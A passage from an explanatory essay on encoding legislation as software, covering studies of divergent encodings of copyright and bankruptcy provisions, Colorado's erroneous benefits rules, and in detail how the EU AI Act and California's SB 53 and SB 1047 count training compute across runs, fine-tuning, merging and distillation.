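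Some differences did concern the law. One encoder made "research or study" a single atom, while another wrote an atom for each. An Australian court has considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study, so the single atom loses a distinction that may decide a case. The Act also lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in judging whether a use is fair, and one encoder left out the obligation that "shall" imposes.

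When two competent people encode a provision differently, running both programs on the same facts shows whether the difference matters. If the results always match, the encodings differ only in notation. If they don't, the encoders have to go back to the statute and the cases, which sometimes show that one of them made a mistake, as with "shall". When the statute and cases don't settle the point, more careful coding won't help, because the text leaves the question open. Two engineers could read our sample compute rule correctly and still disagree about whether to count fine-tuning, which would show the drafters that the rule needs another sentence. Encoders often have no other way to find such gaps in advance. Nobody can ask Australian courts to approve an encoding, for example, because they can hear a matter only if it concerns some immediate right, duty or liability.

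Agreement between encodings is weaker evidence of correctness than it appears. The second-week meeting made the encodings more alike by giving everyone the same vocabulary. If the three encoders had adopted the single atom for "research or study" at such a meeting, they would all have lost the distinction between research and study, and the similarity score would have gone up.

### Fifteen versions of a bankruptcy rule

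Escher and colleagues recruited 19 computer scientists, who were advanced students or recent graduates with industry experience, and six second- or third-year law students. Five of the programmers worked alone, eight worked in pairs and six each worked with a law student. Every team received the same excerpt from section 523(a), covering debts from fraud, family support obligations and student loans, and built a web page that asked users questions and gave them advice. The researchers then tested each page on hypothetical debtors who owed different combinations of these debts.

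No one disputes that a person can owe several kinds of debt and that each needs separate treatment, but only two of the fifteen programs handled this correctly. A typical faulty program told a user who owed child support that this debt would survive and then stopped, so a user who also had a student loan never learned that relief might be available.

One of the correct programs came from a mixed team and the other from two programmers. The success rates, one in six and one in nine, are not really different, but with so few teams the study can't establish that lawyers don't help. It does show clearly how the law students' knowledge got lost. Most mixed teams divided the work, like the French administration that Merigoux and colleagues studied. The law student researched the provision and wrote an outline or flowchart, and the programmer coded from it. The outlines often didn't specify whether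 the program should stop or continue after a given answer, so the programmers guessed. They also tended to follow the written outline over later spoken corrections. One law student noticed that the program jumped to the wrong question, but the programmer replied that any fault must lie in the outline, and the team changed nothing further. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

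In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student read passages from judgments aloud, asked what each program file did, and eventually wrote the instructions as a series of if and else-if statements. In the successful pair of programmers, one thought the different debts depended on each other, and the other doubted this and looked up the provision.

American courts disagree about what "undue hardship" means. Most appeals courts apply the Brunner test, which requires the debtor to prove that repayment would rule out a minimal standard of living, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Courts in two regional circuits instead weigh all the relevant circumstances, which is more lenient. None of the nine teams without a law student recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six repeated it to the user verbatim, two borrowed a definition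 from disability law, where it concerns employers, and one was the programmer who left it out. Repeating the phrase resembles how the nationality program handled good character, but a debtor without legal training can hardly answer the question without an explanation of the tests.

All six teams with a law student saw the ambiguity, and five of them resolved it more strictly than the courts do. Three used only the Brunner test, and two merged the two tests into one that no court applies. They also made the wording stricter. For example, one program asked whether users would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", although judges have accepted that a debtor may keep a pet or watch television. The law students did this because they believed that computers need sharp categories. The sixth team told users to see a lawyer. These errors won't average out across many encoders,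 because most encoders want a computable rule and so err in the same direction.

Afterwards, 15 of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks record their program's output as the official outcome of a case. None of the six law students were, though four would have put the program on a legal advice website. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were closer to a hackathon than to a tax software company. All the teams finished within four and a half hours, and they didn't have to follow professional testing standards.

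### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

Even with a state government's resources, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's system for deciding claims for food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, from September 2004 to April 2007, according to Citron. She cites the system's release notes, which record corrections to its rules, so the count would omit any undiscovered errors. The consulting firm Deloitte had counted 175 defects in the Medicaid rules alone in 2005.

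Some of the wrong rules added conditions that were not in the law. The system denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorised. It refused pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". It also stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to a Colorado statute. Others left out conditions, so college students received food stamps without working the required twenty hours a week. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations, and the federal government demanded more than $10 million from the state for overpaid food stamps.

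Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions, but this didn't prevent the errors. Citron attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. When caseworkers knew a rule was wrong, they entered fictitious data to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. Repairs were slow. A newspaper reported the cancer rule in May 2005, but the programmers didn't correct it until March 2007.

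The system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so nobody could trace an error to its source. Citron imagines a woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can increase her food stamps, but the system does not. The caseworker may have entered the stay with her sister wrongly, or a programmer may have excluded everyone who had stayed with relatives. Or the result may have depended on whether she was a "beggar", a question in the system about homeless applicants that appears in no federal or state policy. The cause matters because she can dispute a wrong fact at a hearing, whereas a new rule should have gone out for public comment before it applied to anyone. Citron argues that Colorado's programmers were in effect making policy without that step.

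### Language models as encoders

Some agencies now use software to work out the rules as well as apply them. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues describe understaffed American state agencies that are experimenting with AI to administer benefits. One agency claims its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules, but this doesn't show that the system learned them correctly. To find an error rate, the agency would have to run the system on applicants whose correct entitlement it already knew and sort the failures by kind, as Escher and colleagues did for their teams.

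Errors are easier to find and correct when a model writes code, as *Closing the Loop* proposes for Catala, than when it decides cases itself. People can read the program, test it and correct it once for everyone. Citron could count Colorado's wrong rules because they existed as separate entries that programmers corrected one by one. A model that goes straight from an applicant's file to a decision leaves no such list, so anyone looking for a wrong rule has to infer it from many decisions.

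The mistakes people make are a reasonable guide to what to test for. Two human teams searched for "undue hardship" and found disability law instead, and a model that has learned from both kinds of text might confuse them too. A test for this would need a debtor whose result differs under the two definitions. Developers can also have the model encode a provision several times and compare the programs, which costs far less than hiring several encoders. But every run draws on the same training, so a misreading the model has learned could appear in all of them.

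### What each check catches

Suppose someone puts one error of each kind into a version of the Catala program for Articles 51 and 52 that includes the dates. Three of the usual checks would give the following results.

| Planted error | Second, independent encoding | Test cases with known answers | Automatic check for gaps and conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's rebuttal is missing | Catches it: the programs differ once the Commission accepts a rebuttal | Catch it if one case has an accepted rebuttal | Misses it: the shorter program is still consistent |
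| "And" replaces "or" | Catches it | Catch it with any undisputed model above the threshold | Misses it |
| A library's default rounds "six months after 31 August" | Catches it only if the two encoders' libraries round differently | Catch it only if a case starts at the end of a month | Catches it if the check covers date rounding |
| The threshold is out of date | Catches it only if the second encoder used the newer text | Catch it only if someone has updated the cases | Misses it |
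| A benchmark score replaces the Commission's decision | Catches it unless both encoders took the shortcut | Catch it only if the score and the decision point different ways | Misses it |

A second encoding works well here, assuming the encoders make different mistakes. The bankruptcy study casts doubt on that, because several teams separately decided that a student loan could cancel a debt from fraud, and comparing two of their programs would have shown agreement. A comparison also finds only the differences that the chosen facts bring out, which is why the Catala team's test households did not expose the error in the French family-benefits simulator.

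Pairing a programmer with a lawyer works best against borrowed definitions and overlooked ambiguities, which the programmers working without a lawyer didn't recognise. It helps much less with errors that arise between the lawyer's notes and the code, unless the lawyer also helps to choose the test cases and looks at the results. The lawyer doesn't need to learn to program to do this, since any of the law students could have asked what happened to a debtor with both child support and a student loan.

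Decided cases make good tests because a court has supplied the answer. But a new statute has no decided cases, and people mostly litigate the difficult points, so encoders also need to write ordinary cases of their own. Even a few can reveal errors. When auditors ran six food stamp cases through Texas's benefits system in 2007, it got four wrong. The contractor that built Colorado's system never tested whether its rules matched the policy. After each amendment, encoders need to rerun every test, because a new rule can interfere with an old one, and update the expected answers where the law has changed.

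Checks for gaps and conflicts, such as CUTECat's search for overlapping exceptions, can be run without legal knowledge, but for the same reason they miss rules that are illegal without contradicting any other rule in the program. Colorado's income limit for cancer patients would have passed such a check.

Proofs about dates are limited in the same way as the Catala compiler's proof. Monat and colleagues proved that, whether a program rounds up or down, adding a period to a valid date gives a valid date, and starting earlier never gives a later result. Both theorems hold for a program that gives the widower until 28 February and for one that gives him until 1 March, but which program is correct depends on how a court would read section 121.

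## Counting training compute

The Catala program for Article 51 takes training compute as a single input, and even a correct encoding can return the wrong verdict if that figure is wrong. No instrument measures training compute, so the developer has to decide which computation to count and then estimate the amount, often before training has started. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the EU's AI Office has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand technical documentation from companies that provide general-purpose models, evaluate the models and issue fines. The European Commission, which includes the office, can fine a provider that fails to notify it of a model that passes the threshold, so a mistake in the figure can lead to a fine.

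### Recital 111

Article 51 refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, measured in floating-point operations. The Act's definition of such an operation, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". An assignment stores a number in memory without doing any arithmetic, so a literal count would include every stored number as well as every multiplication and addition. Chip makers leave storage out of their speed ratings, and the Commission leaves it out of both the formulas it recommends, so the literal count would be higher than one based on those ratings or formulas.

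The Act's main explanation of "cumulative" is on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but impose no duties themselves. Recital 111 includes in the total any computation used for activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model).

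The word "intended" is hard for a program to check, because a program can count operations but cannot observe why someone ran them. A developer that uses part of its fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse requests for help with weapons could argue that this training was meant to restrict the model and so falls outside the recital. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out that argument by including all computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, whatever its purpose.

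### What the Commission counts

The European Commission set out its counting rules in an annex to those guidelines. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a general rule, providers should count all the compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission considers a complete list of methods impossible because they change so quickly, so it gives examples of compute that counts and compute that does not.

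If a model trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the compute used to generate that data, including any samples it threw away. In the Commission's example, a company generates 100 samples and selects the best 10 for training. It must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10.

Providers need not count:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because nobody may be able to tell it from other public data
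- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluating a model or red-teaming it (trying to make it misbehave in order to find its weaknesses)
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in generating synthetic data
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning
- the recalculation of intermediate results that a chip discarded to save memory

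The Commission also has rules for models merged or distilled from others, which depend on what counts as one training run.

Several of these exclusions depend on facts that a log of operations would not contain. If the company keeps 10 of the 100 samples in the earlier example, all 100 count, but if it decides that the whole batch is poor and deletes it, the batch becomes a failed experiment and none of it counts, even though the chips did the same work. Running a model on a thousand maths problems to see how good it is counts as evaluation, but running it on the same problems to produce answers for reinforcement learning contributes to its capabilities. A program can apply the rules only if someone labels each job with what happened to its results.

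The rule on public data also lets a provider change the total after training. If a company publishes a private dataset it generated, the computation spent on generating it apparently no longer counts, although the model has not changed. A company that buys private synthetic data should, on the wording of the guidelines, include the computation used to generate it, but the seller has the logs of that computation.

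The guidelines also use "training compute" for two different totals. For deciding whether a model carries systemic risk, the term means the cumulative total. For other models, it means only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The Commission compares this narrower total with a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which it generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^22 FLOP for a small model's parameter updates and another 4 × 10^22 to generate private data. The model is below 10^23 on the narrower count and above it on the cumulative one. A program that used a single `training_compute` variable for both tests would use the wrong total in one of them.

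### The hardware formula

Providers may use any method of estimation that is accurate enough, and the European Commission describes two. One starts from the chips:

C = N · L · H · U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second and U is utilisation, the average percentage of that speed the chips achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

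The Commission works through this formula for an image generator that it calls Model B. According to the model's documentation, it took 200,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s. Multiplying by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds, which is N times L. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50 per cent utilisation:

C = 7.2 × 10^8 · 3 × 10^14 · 0.5 ≈ 10^23 FLOP

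The exact product is 1.08 × 10^23. The threshold for a general-purpose model is compute greater than 10^23, so a program would return true for the exact product and false for the Commission's rounded figure. The same thing could happen at the higher threshold of 10^25, because the European Commission asks providers to report estimates to two significant figures. An estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 would be reported as 1.0 × 10^25, which is not greater than 10^25. A program should therefore compare the estimate with the threshold before rounding.

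The Model B calculation assumes that the chips ran at 50 per cent of their peak speed. If they achieved less than about 46 per cent, the model falls below 10^23, and utilisation is often lower than that. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for other calculations to finish.

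The peak speed is another source of error because a chip has several peak speeds. Developers can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the number of bits typically doubles the chip's operations per second. The Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues also favor equal counting, because models trained with the same number of operations at 32 and 16 bits perform almost equally well. A provider that trained in 8 bits but used the chip's 16-bit speed would report about half the correct figure.

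Some researchers have built models that replace most multiplications with much simpler binary operations and additions, and the rule that all operations count equally doesn't settle how to count their training compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual estimate for such a model might fall by a factor of about 38, but they base that factor on the energy the operations use. Using less energy doesn't reduce the number of operations, so the adjustment conflicts with the equal-counting rule. If a developer did the additions on whole numbers, the Act's definition of a floating-point operation wouldn't cover them.

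The hardware formula also can't separate computation that counts from computation that doesn't. If a provider evaluates a model on the same chips that are training it, the evaluation raises the chips' utilisation and is included in the total. According to Erben and colleagues, current tools can't measure a chip's utilisation separately for each of several programs running on it, so a provider that wanted to exclude some jobs would have to run them on different machines. Recalculation to save memory causes the same problem. Repeating all the calculations that produced a model's prediction can increase the operations in a training step by as much as a third. The provider need not count these repeated operations, but the formula includes them because the chips perform them.

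### The architecture formula

The other method starts from the model and its data. For large language models of the common transformer design, the European Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are the words and fragments of words that the model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model uses its parameters to predict the next token, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. In the backward pass, the software works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter.

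The Commission's Model A is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 · 3.8 × 10^9 · 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The developer can apply this formula before training starts, without assuming anything about utilisation, but each of its two inputs is easy to misread.

D is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats. Model G, another of the Commission's examples, made 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. A programmer who entered the size of the dataset as D would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

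P can be miscounted because many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters and offers the formula for some "dense" models, in which every token uses all of them. For a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues would count only the active parameters. A model might have 400 billion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for any one token, and be trained on 13 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute would be 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP if only the active parameters were counted, and 3.1 × 10^25, about three times the EU threshold, if all of them were.

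The shortcut also leaves out some of the work of relating each token to the others in the text, which grows with the length of the text. To make sure this is negligible, the European Commission limits the formula to "large" models, which a footnote defines as models with significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. But a model with a billion parameters meets that condition unless its input is close to 12 billion tokens long, so a predicate that copied the footnote would never exclude a model in practice. The condition that makes the shortcut accurate concerns the model's width, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent each token, which is usually in the thousands. The footnote probably has the number of parameters where it should have the width.

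The resulting error is often small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the shortcut's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 per cent. However, only about 5 per cent of that model's training used very long texts, and they recommend a finer formula if developers start to train mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

The Commission also gives a more general formula for other neural networks, but it doesn't match the accompanying explanation. The explanation multiplies the operations in a full pass (forward and backward) by the number of full passes, while the formula multiplies them by the number of forward passes. The two numbers are equal in pre-training. In reinforcement learning, however, the model first generates answers, which takes only forward passes, and then trains on them. If it trains once on every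 token it generates, the correct count is eight operations per parameter for each token, with two for generation and six for training. The explanation gives six because it omits generation, and the formula gives twelve because it counts a backward pass during generation that never happened. Since both counts are wrong, an encoder can't use either version.

### The study for the Joint Research Centre

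Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, managed a group of outside experts who advised on how to apply the Act to general-purpose models and commented on the draft guidelines. The study by Erben, Negele and colleagues came out of that work and does not represent the Commission's position. One co-author, Lennart Heim, had argued for compute thresholds a year earlier in joint work with Koessler. The study proposes three rules.

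Under the inclusion rule, a developer counts all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the model it deploys. Under the study's test for unclear cases, computation counts if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state.

Erben and colleagues illustrate the test with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. To choose each move, the program searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on that move took only about 10^11 FLOP, so a developer who counted only the training updates would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. The search counts under the test because the moves it produced were useful for training only at AlphaGo Zero's level of play at the time.

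The same test excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data that another model could use just as well. Erben and colleagues treat this data like text written by people. A developer can store it, sell it or use it to train several models, and an auditor who finds it in a dataset may be unable to tell which model produced it. Erben and colleagues also want to avoid treating a company that generates data differently from one that buys it. These practical reasons are sensible, but the exclusion is hard to reconcile with the recital, which names synthetic data generation as something that counts, as the study acknowledges. The Commission's rule is therefore the stronger reading of the Act, though it is harder to check.

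| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Answers a model generates for its own reinforcement learning | Counts under the general rule | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data that could train any model | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count |
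| Evaluations and failed experiments | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training a reward model | Does not count | Does not count, unless the two models learn from each other |

Their estimation rule requires a developer to use both formulas and take the geometric mean of the results (the square root of their product). The study compares the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so the gap for a particular model can be much wider. When one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is about 1.18 times the lower one.

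Averaging gives everyone the same procedure, but it doesn't make the result more accurate when the two methods measure different things. If the hardware figure is higher because it includes evaluations, which the inclusion rule leaves out, the mean still includes part of them. The study's annex also differs from its main text by specifying the harmonic mean, which can change the verdict. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, which differ by a factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24, on opposite sides of a 10^25 threshold.

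Erben and colleagues also want regulators to compare the two estimates, because a large gap could reveal compute that a developer has left out. This check works only if the developer measures utilisation without using the architecture formula. One common method does use it. The developer measures how many tokens the cluster processes per second, multiplies by 6P to get operations per second, and divides by the chips' combined peak speed. The hardware formula then multiplies this utilisation figure by the peak speed and the running time, so the peak speed cancels out and the result is 6PD, the same as the architecture estimate.

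Under the study's significance rule, developers need not track in detail operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. The study reached this figure by rounding up the 18 per cent gap that remains after averaging. In one of its examples, Tülu 405B, developers used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to train a model to prefer better answers over worse ones, while training the original model had taken 4 × 10^25. Applying a threshold does not require a precise record of an item that small. But the exemption could also cover much larger items. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20 per cent of its compute for its R1 model on post-training, which made the model much better at reasoning.

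### One model, several totals

Suppose a company pre-trains a dense language model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens. The architecture formula gives 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The company then uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, including the compute for generating the model's answers. Before training, it had used an older model to write practice problems, which took 1 × 10^24 FLOP. It keeps these problems private but could use them to train other models.

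The company now has to say whether training compute is greater than 10^25.

| Counting rule | Calculation (in units of 10^24 FLOP) | Total | Greater than 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7.8 | 7.8 × 10^24 | False |
| Inclusion rule of Erben and colleagues | 7.8 + 2 | 9.8 × 10^24 | False |
| Commission's guidelines | 7.8 + 2 + 1 | 1.08 × 10^25 | True |
| Inclusion rule and geometric mean of Erben and colleagues | √(9.8 × 13.7) | 1.16 × 10^25 | True |

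The last row assumes that the company's hardware estimate is 1.4 times its architecture estimate, or about 1.37 × 10^25. With the same logs, the company would have to notify the Commission under two of these rules and not under the other two. Pre-training alone is the count that Heim and Koessler preferred in 2024, and none of the four rules is an obvious mistake. Erben and colleagues' own procedure gives a different verdict depending on whether the company stops after deciding what to include or goes on to average the estimates. (They also recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, which would put this model well below the line on every count.)

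The Commission's rule also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded, a detail that is easy to overlook. If the company kept only one in ten of the problems its older model wrote, and a programmer counted only those, the synthetic data would contribute 1 × 10^23 instead of 1 × 10^24. The total would then be 9.9 × 10^24, and the predicate would return false, so the presumption of systemic risk would not be applied. Under the same rule, publishing the practice problems would also lower the total, to 9.8 × 10^24.

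The study's 20 per cent rule could have a larger effect. Reinforcement learning makes up 20.4 per cent of the 9.8 × 10^24 total, so the company has to track it. If the company had used 1.9 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the share would be 19.6 per cent and it could claim the exemption. It is not entirely clear from the study whether exempt compute still counts towards the total, which would be 9.7 × 10^24 with it and 7.8 × 10^24 without it. An encoder would have to enter either an approximate figure or zero for the exempt items, and zero is a poor choice when they could make up nearly a fifth of the total.

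In an encoding, it's better to keep the parts of the total separate than to accept one figure from the developer. In Catala's notation, slightly simplified, the Commission's reading of this case would be:

```
definition training_compute equals
  pre_training
  + reinforcement_learning
  + private_synthetic_data
```

Anyone who thinks synthetic data should not count can then point to the last line, and a regulator can run the program with and without that line. If the verdict is the same both times, the legal question doesn't matter for that model. If the verdict changes, it depends on how the recital is read, and more precise measurement would not settle that. A developer that submits only a total of 9.8 × 10^24 has already chosen a reading, and nobody can tell which from the number.

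### The 30 per cent margin

The European Commission accepts any estimation method if the provider, in its best judgement, considers the result accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The provider must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission allows this much error partly because providers often have to make the estimate before training is complete, when they can only forecast utilisation and may still change their plans.

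Suppose our company had skipped the synthetic data and used only 1 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, so that its estimate was 8.8 × 10^24. With an error of up to 30 per cent either way, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6.2 × 10^24 to 1.14 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold. The same is true of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, which includes every total in the table above. A program that compares only the estimate with 10^25 will return a definite answer in all these cases, even though the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

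A programmer could easily encode the margin wrongly. The Commission defines it as a percentage of the reported estimate, whereas engineers often state an error as a percentage of the true value. With a 30 per cent margin, an estimate of 7.5 × 10^24 has an upper limit of 9.75 × 10^24 under the Commission's definition, which is below the threshold. If the margin is a percentage of the true value, the upper limit is 7.5 × 10^24 divided by 0.7, or about 1.07 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

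The 30 per cent margin is also narrower than the average gap between the two formulas. If a provider's hardware estimate is 1.4 times its architecture estimate, a 30 per cent margin around the higher figure just includes the lower one, but the same margin around the lower figure does not reach the higher one. A provider that calculates both and reports only the lower therefore needs a reason to think it more accurate, such as a record showing that the extra operations were evaluations. Without one, it would have trouble defending the estimate as its best judgement.

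The margin covers uncertainty about how much computation took place and does not excuse a provider for applying the wrong counting rule. In our example, leaving out the private synthetic data lowers the Commission's total by about 9 per cent, well within the margin. But a company that leaves the data out is estimating a different quantity, and would still get 9.8 × 10^24 with perfect logs.

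## Deciding what counts as one training run

A company with a perfect log of every operation its chips performed would still have to decide which operations belong to the same model. The laws treat a model's training as a single job with a beginning and an end, but developers seldom work that way. They abandon a run and return to an earlier saved copy, start a new model from an old one's weights, or average several copies into one. Then they release the result, and other companies train it further.

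### A graph of runs

One way to keep track of this history is to draw it as a graph. Each point is a training run, labelled with the compute it used and the company that carried it out. An arrow connects two runs if the later one started from weights that the earlier one produced. A model's total is the compute of every run whose weights it inherits, counting each run once:

total(M) = sum of c(r), over every run r from which arrows lead to M

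Here c(r) is the compute of run r. The formula leaves out a failed run that passed on no weights, and Erben and colleagues also leave out such "discarded branches". A discarded branch can be part of a single job. Suppose engineers train for forty days, notice that the model has been getting worse for the last ten, and restart from the copy they saved on day 30. Only the first thirty of those forty days count toward the model's compute, although the same chips ran throughout. An estimate based on chip-hours includes all forty days unless someone subtracts the ten.

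Counting each training run once matters when merged models share an ancestor. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tunes one copy on medical texts and another on legal texts with 1 × 10^24 each, and merges them by averaging their weights. The merged model's total is 8 × 10^24. If a programmer defines a model's total as its own run plus the totals of its parents, the program counts the pre-training twice and returns 1.4 × 10^25. That is above the EU threshold, but it includes 6 × 10^24 operations that nobody performed. The European Commission tells providers to include the compute behind all the weights in a merged model but doesn't mention shared ancestors. Erben and colleagues would explicitly count the shared model once.

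Erben and colleagues treat other combinations differently. If a developer assembles a mixture of experts from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the sum is 10^26. They would count only the largest component, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new capabilities. That gives exactly 10^25, and the presumption applies only above that figure, so the new model falls just outside it. They concede that a company could hide compute this way by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. When a developer fuses separately trained text and image models, however, Erben and colleagues would add the totals. Both cases look the same in the graph, with several finished models leading into one, so a person would have to label each join before a program could apply the right rule. The Commission's guidelines are easier to encode because they count the compute used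 to train any earlier weights that a developer builds into a model, even as a starting point.

A graph of how models derive from one another needs a separate kind of arrow for distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", so capabilities pass between them but weights need not. The European Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and used 5 × 10^23 to generate private training data, and the student then used 3 × 10^24 to train on that data. The student's total is 3.5 × 10^24, about a third of the 10^25 threshold, although the teacher's training compute was four times the threshold. Erben and colleagues also leave out the teacher's training compute, partly because nobody can reliably work out how much of it ended up in the student.

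### California's SB 53 and SB 1047

SB 53, the 2025 statute behind our sample rule, adds later work on a model to its original training run. The total includes reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and any other "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The statute doesn't define "material".

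A model's total training compute, including fine-tuning, determines whether it is a frontier model. A person is a "frontier developer", with duties under the Act, only if they have also used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on that model themselves. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model. But on the most natural reading neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used more than 10^26 itself.

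People who encode the rule from a summary can easily lose these conditions. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, counts modifications "applied to the model" but omits the words "the developer". A program based on it might add other people's fine-tuning to the original company's total. The National Law Review describes a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, without mentioning the person's own compute. Under that description, the company that added only 2 × 10^25 would be a frontier developer.

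SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, gave fine-tuning its own threshold instead of counting it as part of the original run. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that a fine-tuned version below that threshold remained a derivative of the original model.

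An earlier version of the fine-tuning rule that a California State Assembly committee analysed had no cost condition. The later one required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Nvidia's H100 chip performs close to 10^15 operations a second, so at 40 per cent utilisation, 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 21 million chip-hours. The cost condition would therefore have excluded a run of that size only if a chip-hour cost less than about 48 cents.

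The table assumes that every run meets the cost conditions.

| Original run | Later fine-tuning | SB 53 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25, same company | Frontier model, and the company is a frontier developer | Unclear: the definition doesn't specify whether to add the two |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25, another company | Frontier model with no frontier developer | Unclear for the same reason |
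| 1.2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25, another company | Frontier model, but the second company is not a frontier developer | Derivative of the original |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25, another company | Frontier model, but the second company is not a frontier developer | New covered model |

SB 53 also needs a test for when an updated model counts as new, because a developer must publish a transparency report for each "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. AGORA's copy of the law has no numerical test for this. A large developer has to describe in its own published safety framework how it decides, so the input to a program would differ between companies.

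### One provider, one model

The European Commission starts a model's "lifecycle" at the beginning of the large pre-training run. Any further development by the provider, or by a contractor on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, even after release. A provider that issues five updates in a year therefore still has one model, with a growing total of training compute.

The guidelines interpret "model" broadly because providers may use techniques such as distillation to develop one. If the student in the earlier example belongs to the same company as its teacher, it could count as a later stage of the teacher and carry the teacher's duties. But under the rule on compute, only 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP counts toward the student. The guidelines don't explain how to reconcile the two rules, so anyone encoding them would have to choose.

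A separate rule covers changes made by other companies, so the program must take the owner of each run as an input. The owner is not always obvious. For example, a customer may fine-tune a model through an online service while the original developer keeps the weights on its own computers. The Commission decides such cases individually and treats control of the weights as an important factor.

### The one-third test

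When a company modifies someone else's model, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since that is hard to measure, the European Commission suggests checking whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion, so it is not meant to settle every case.

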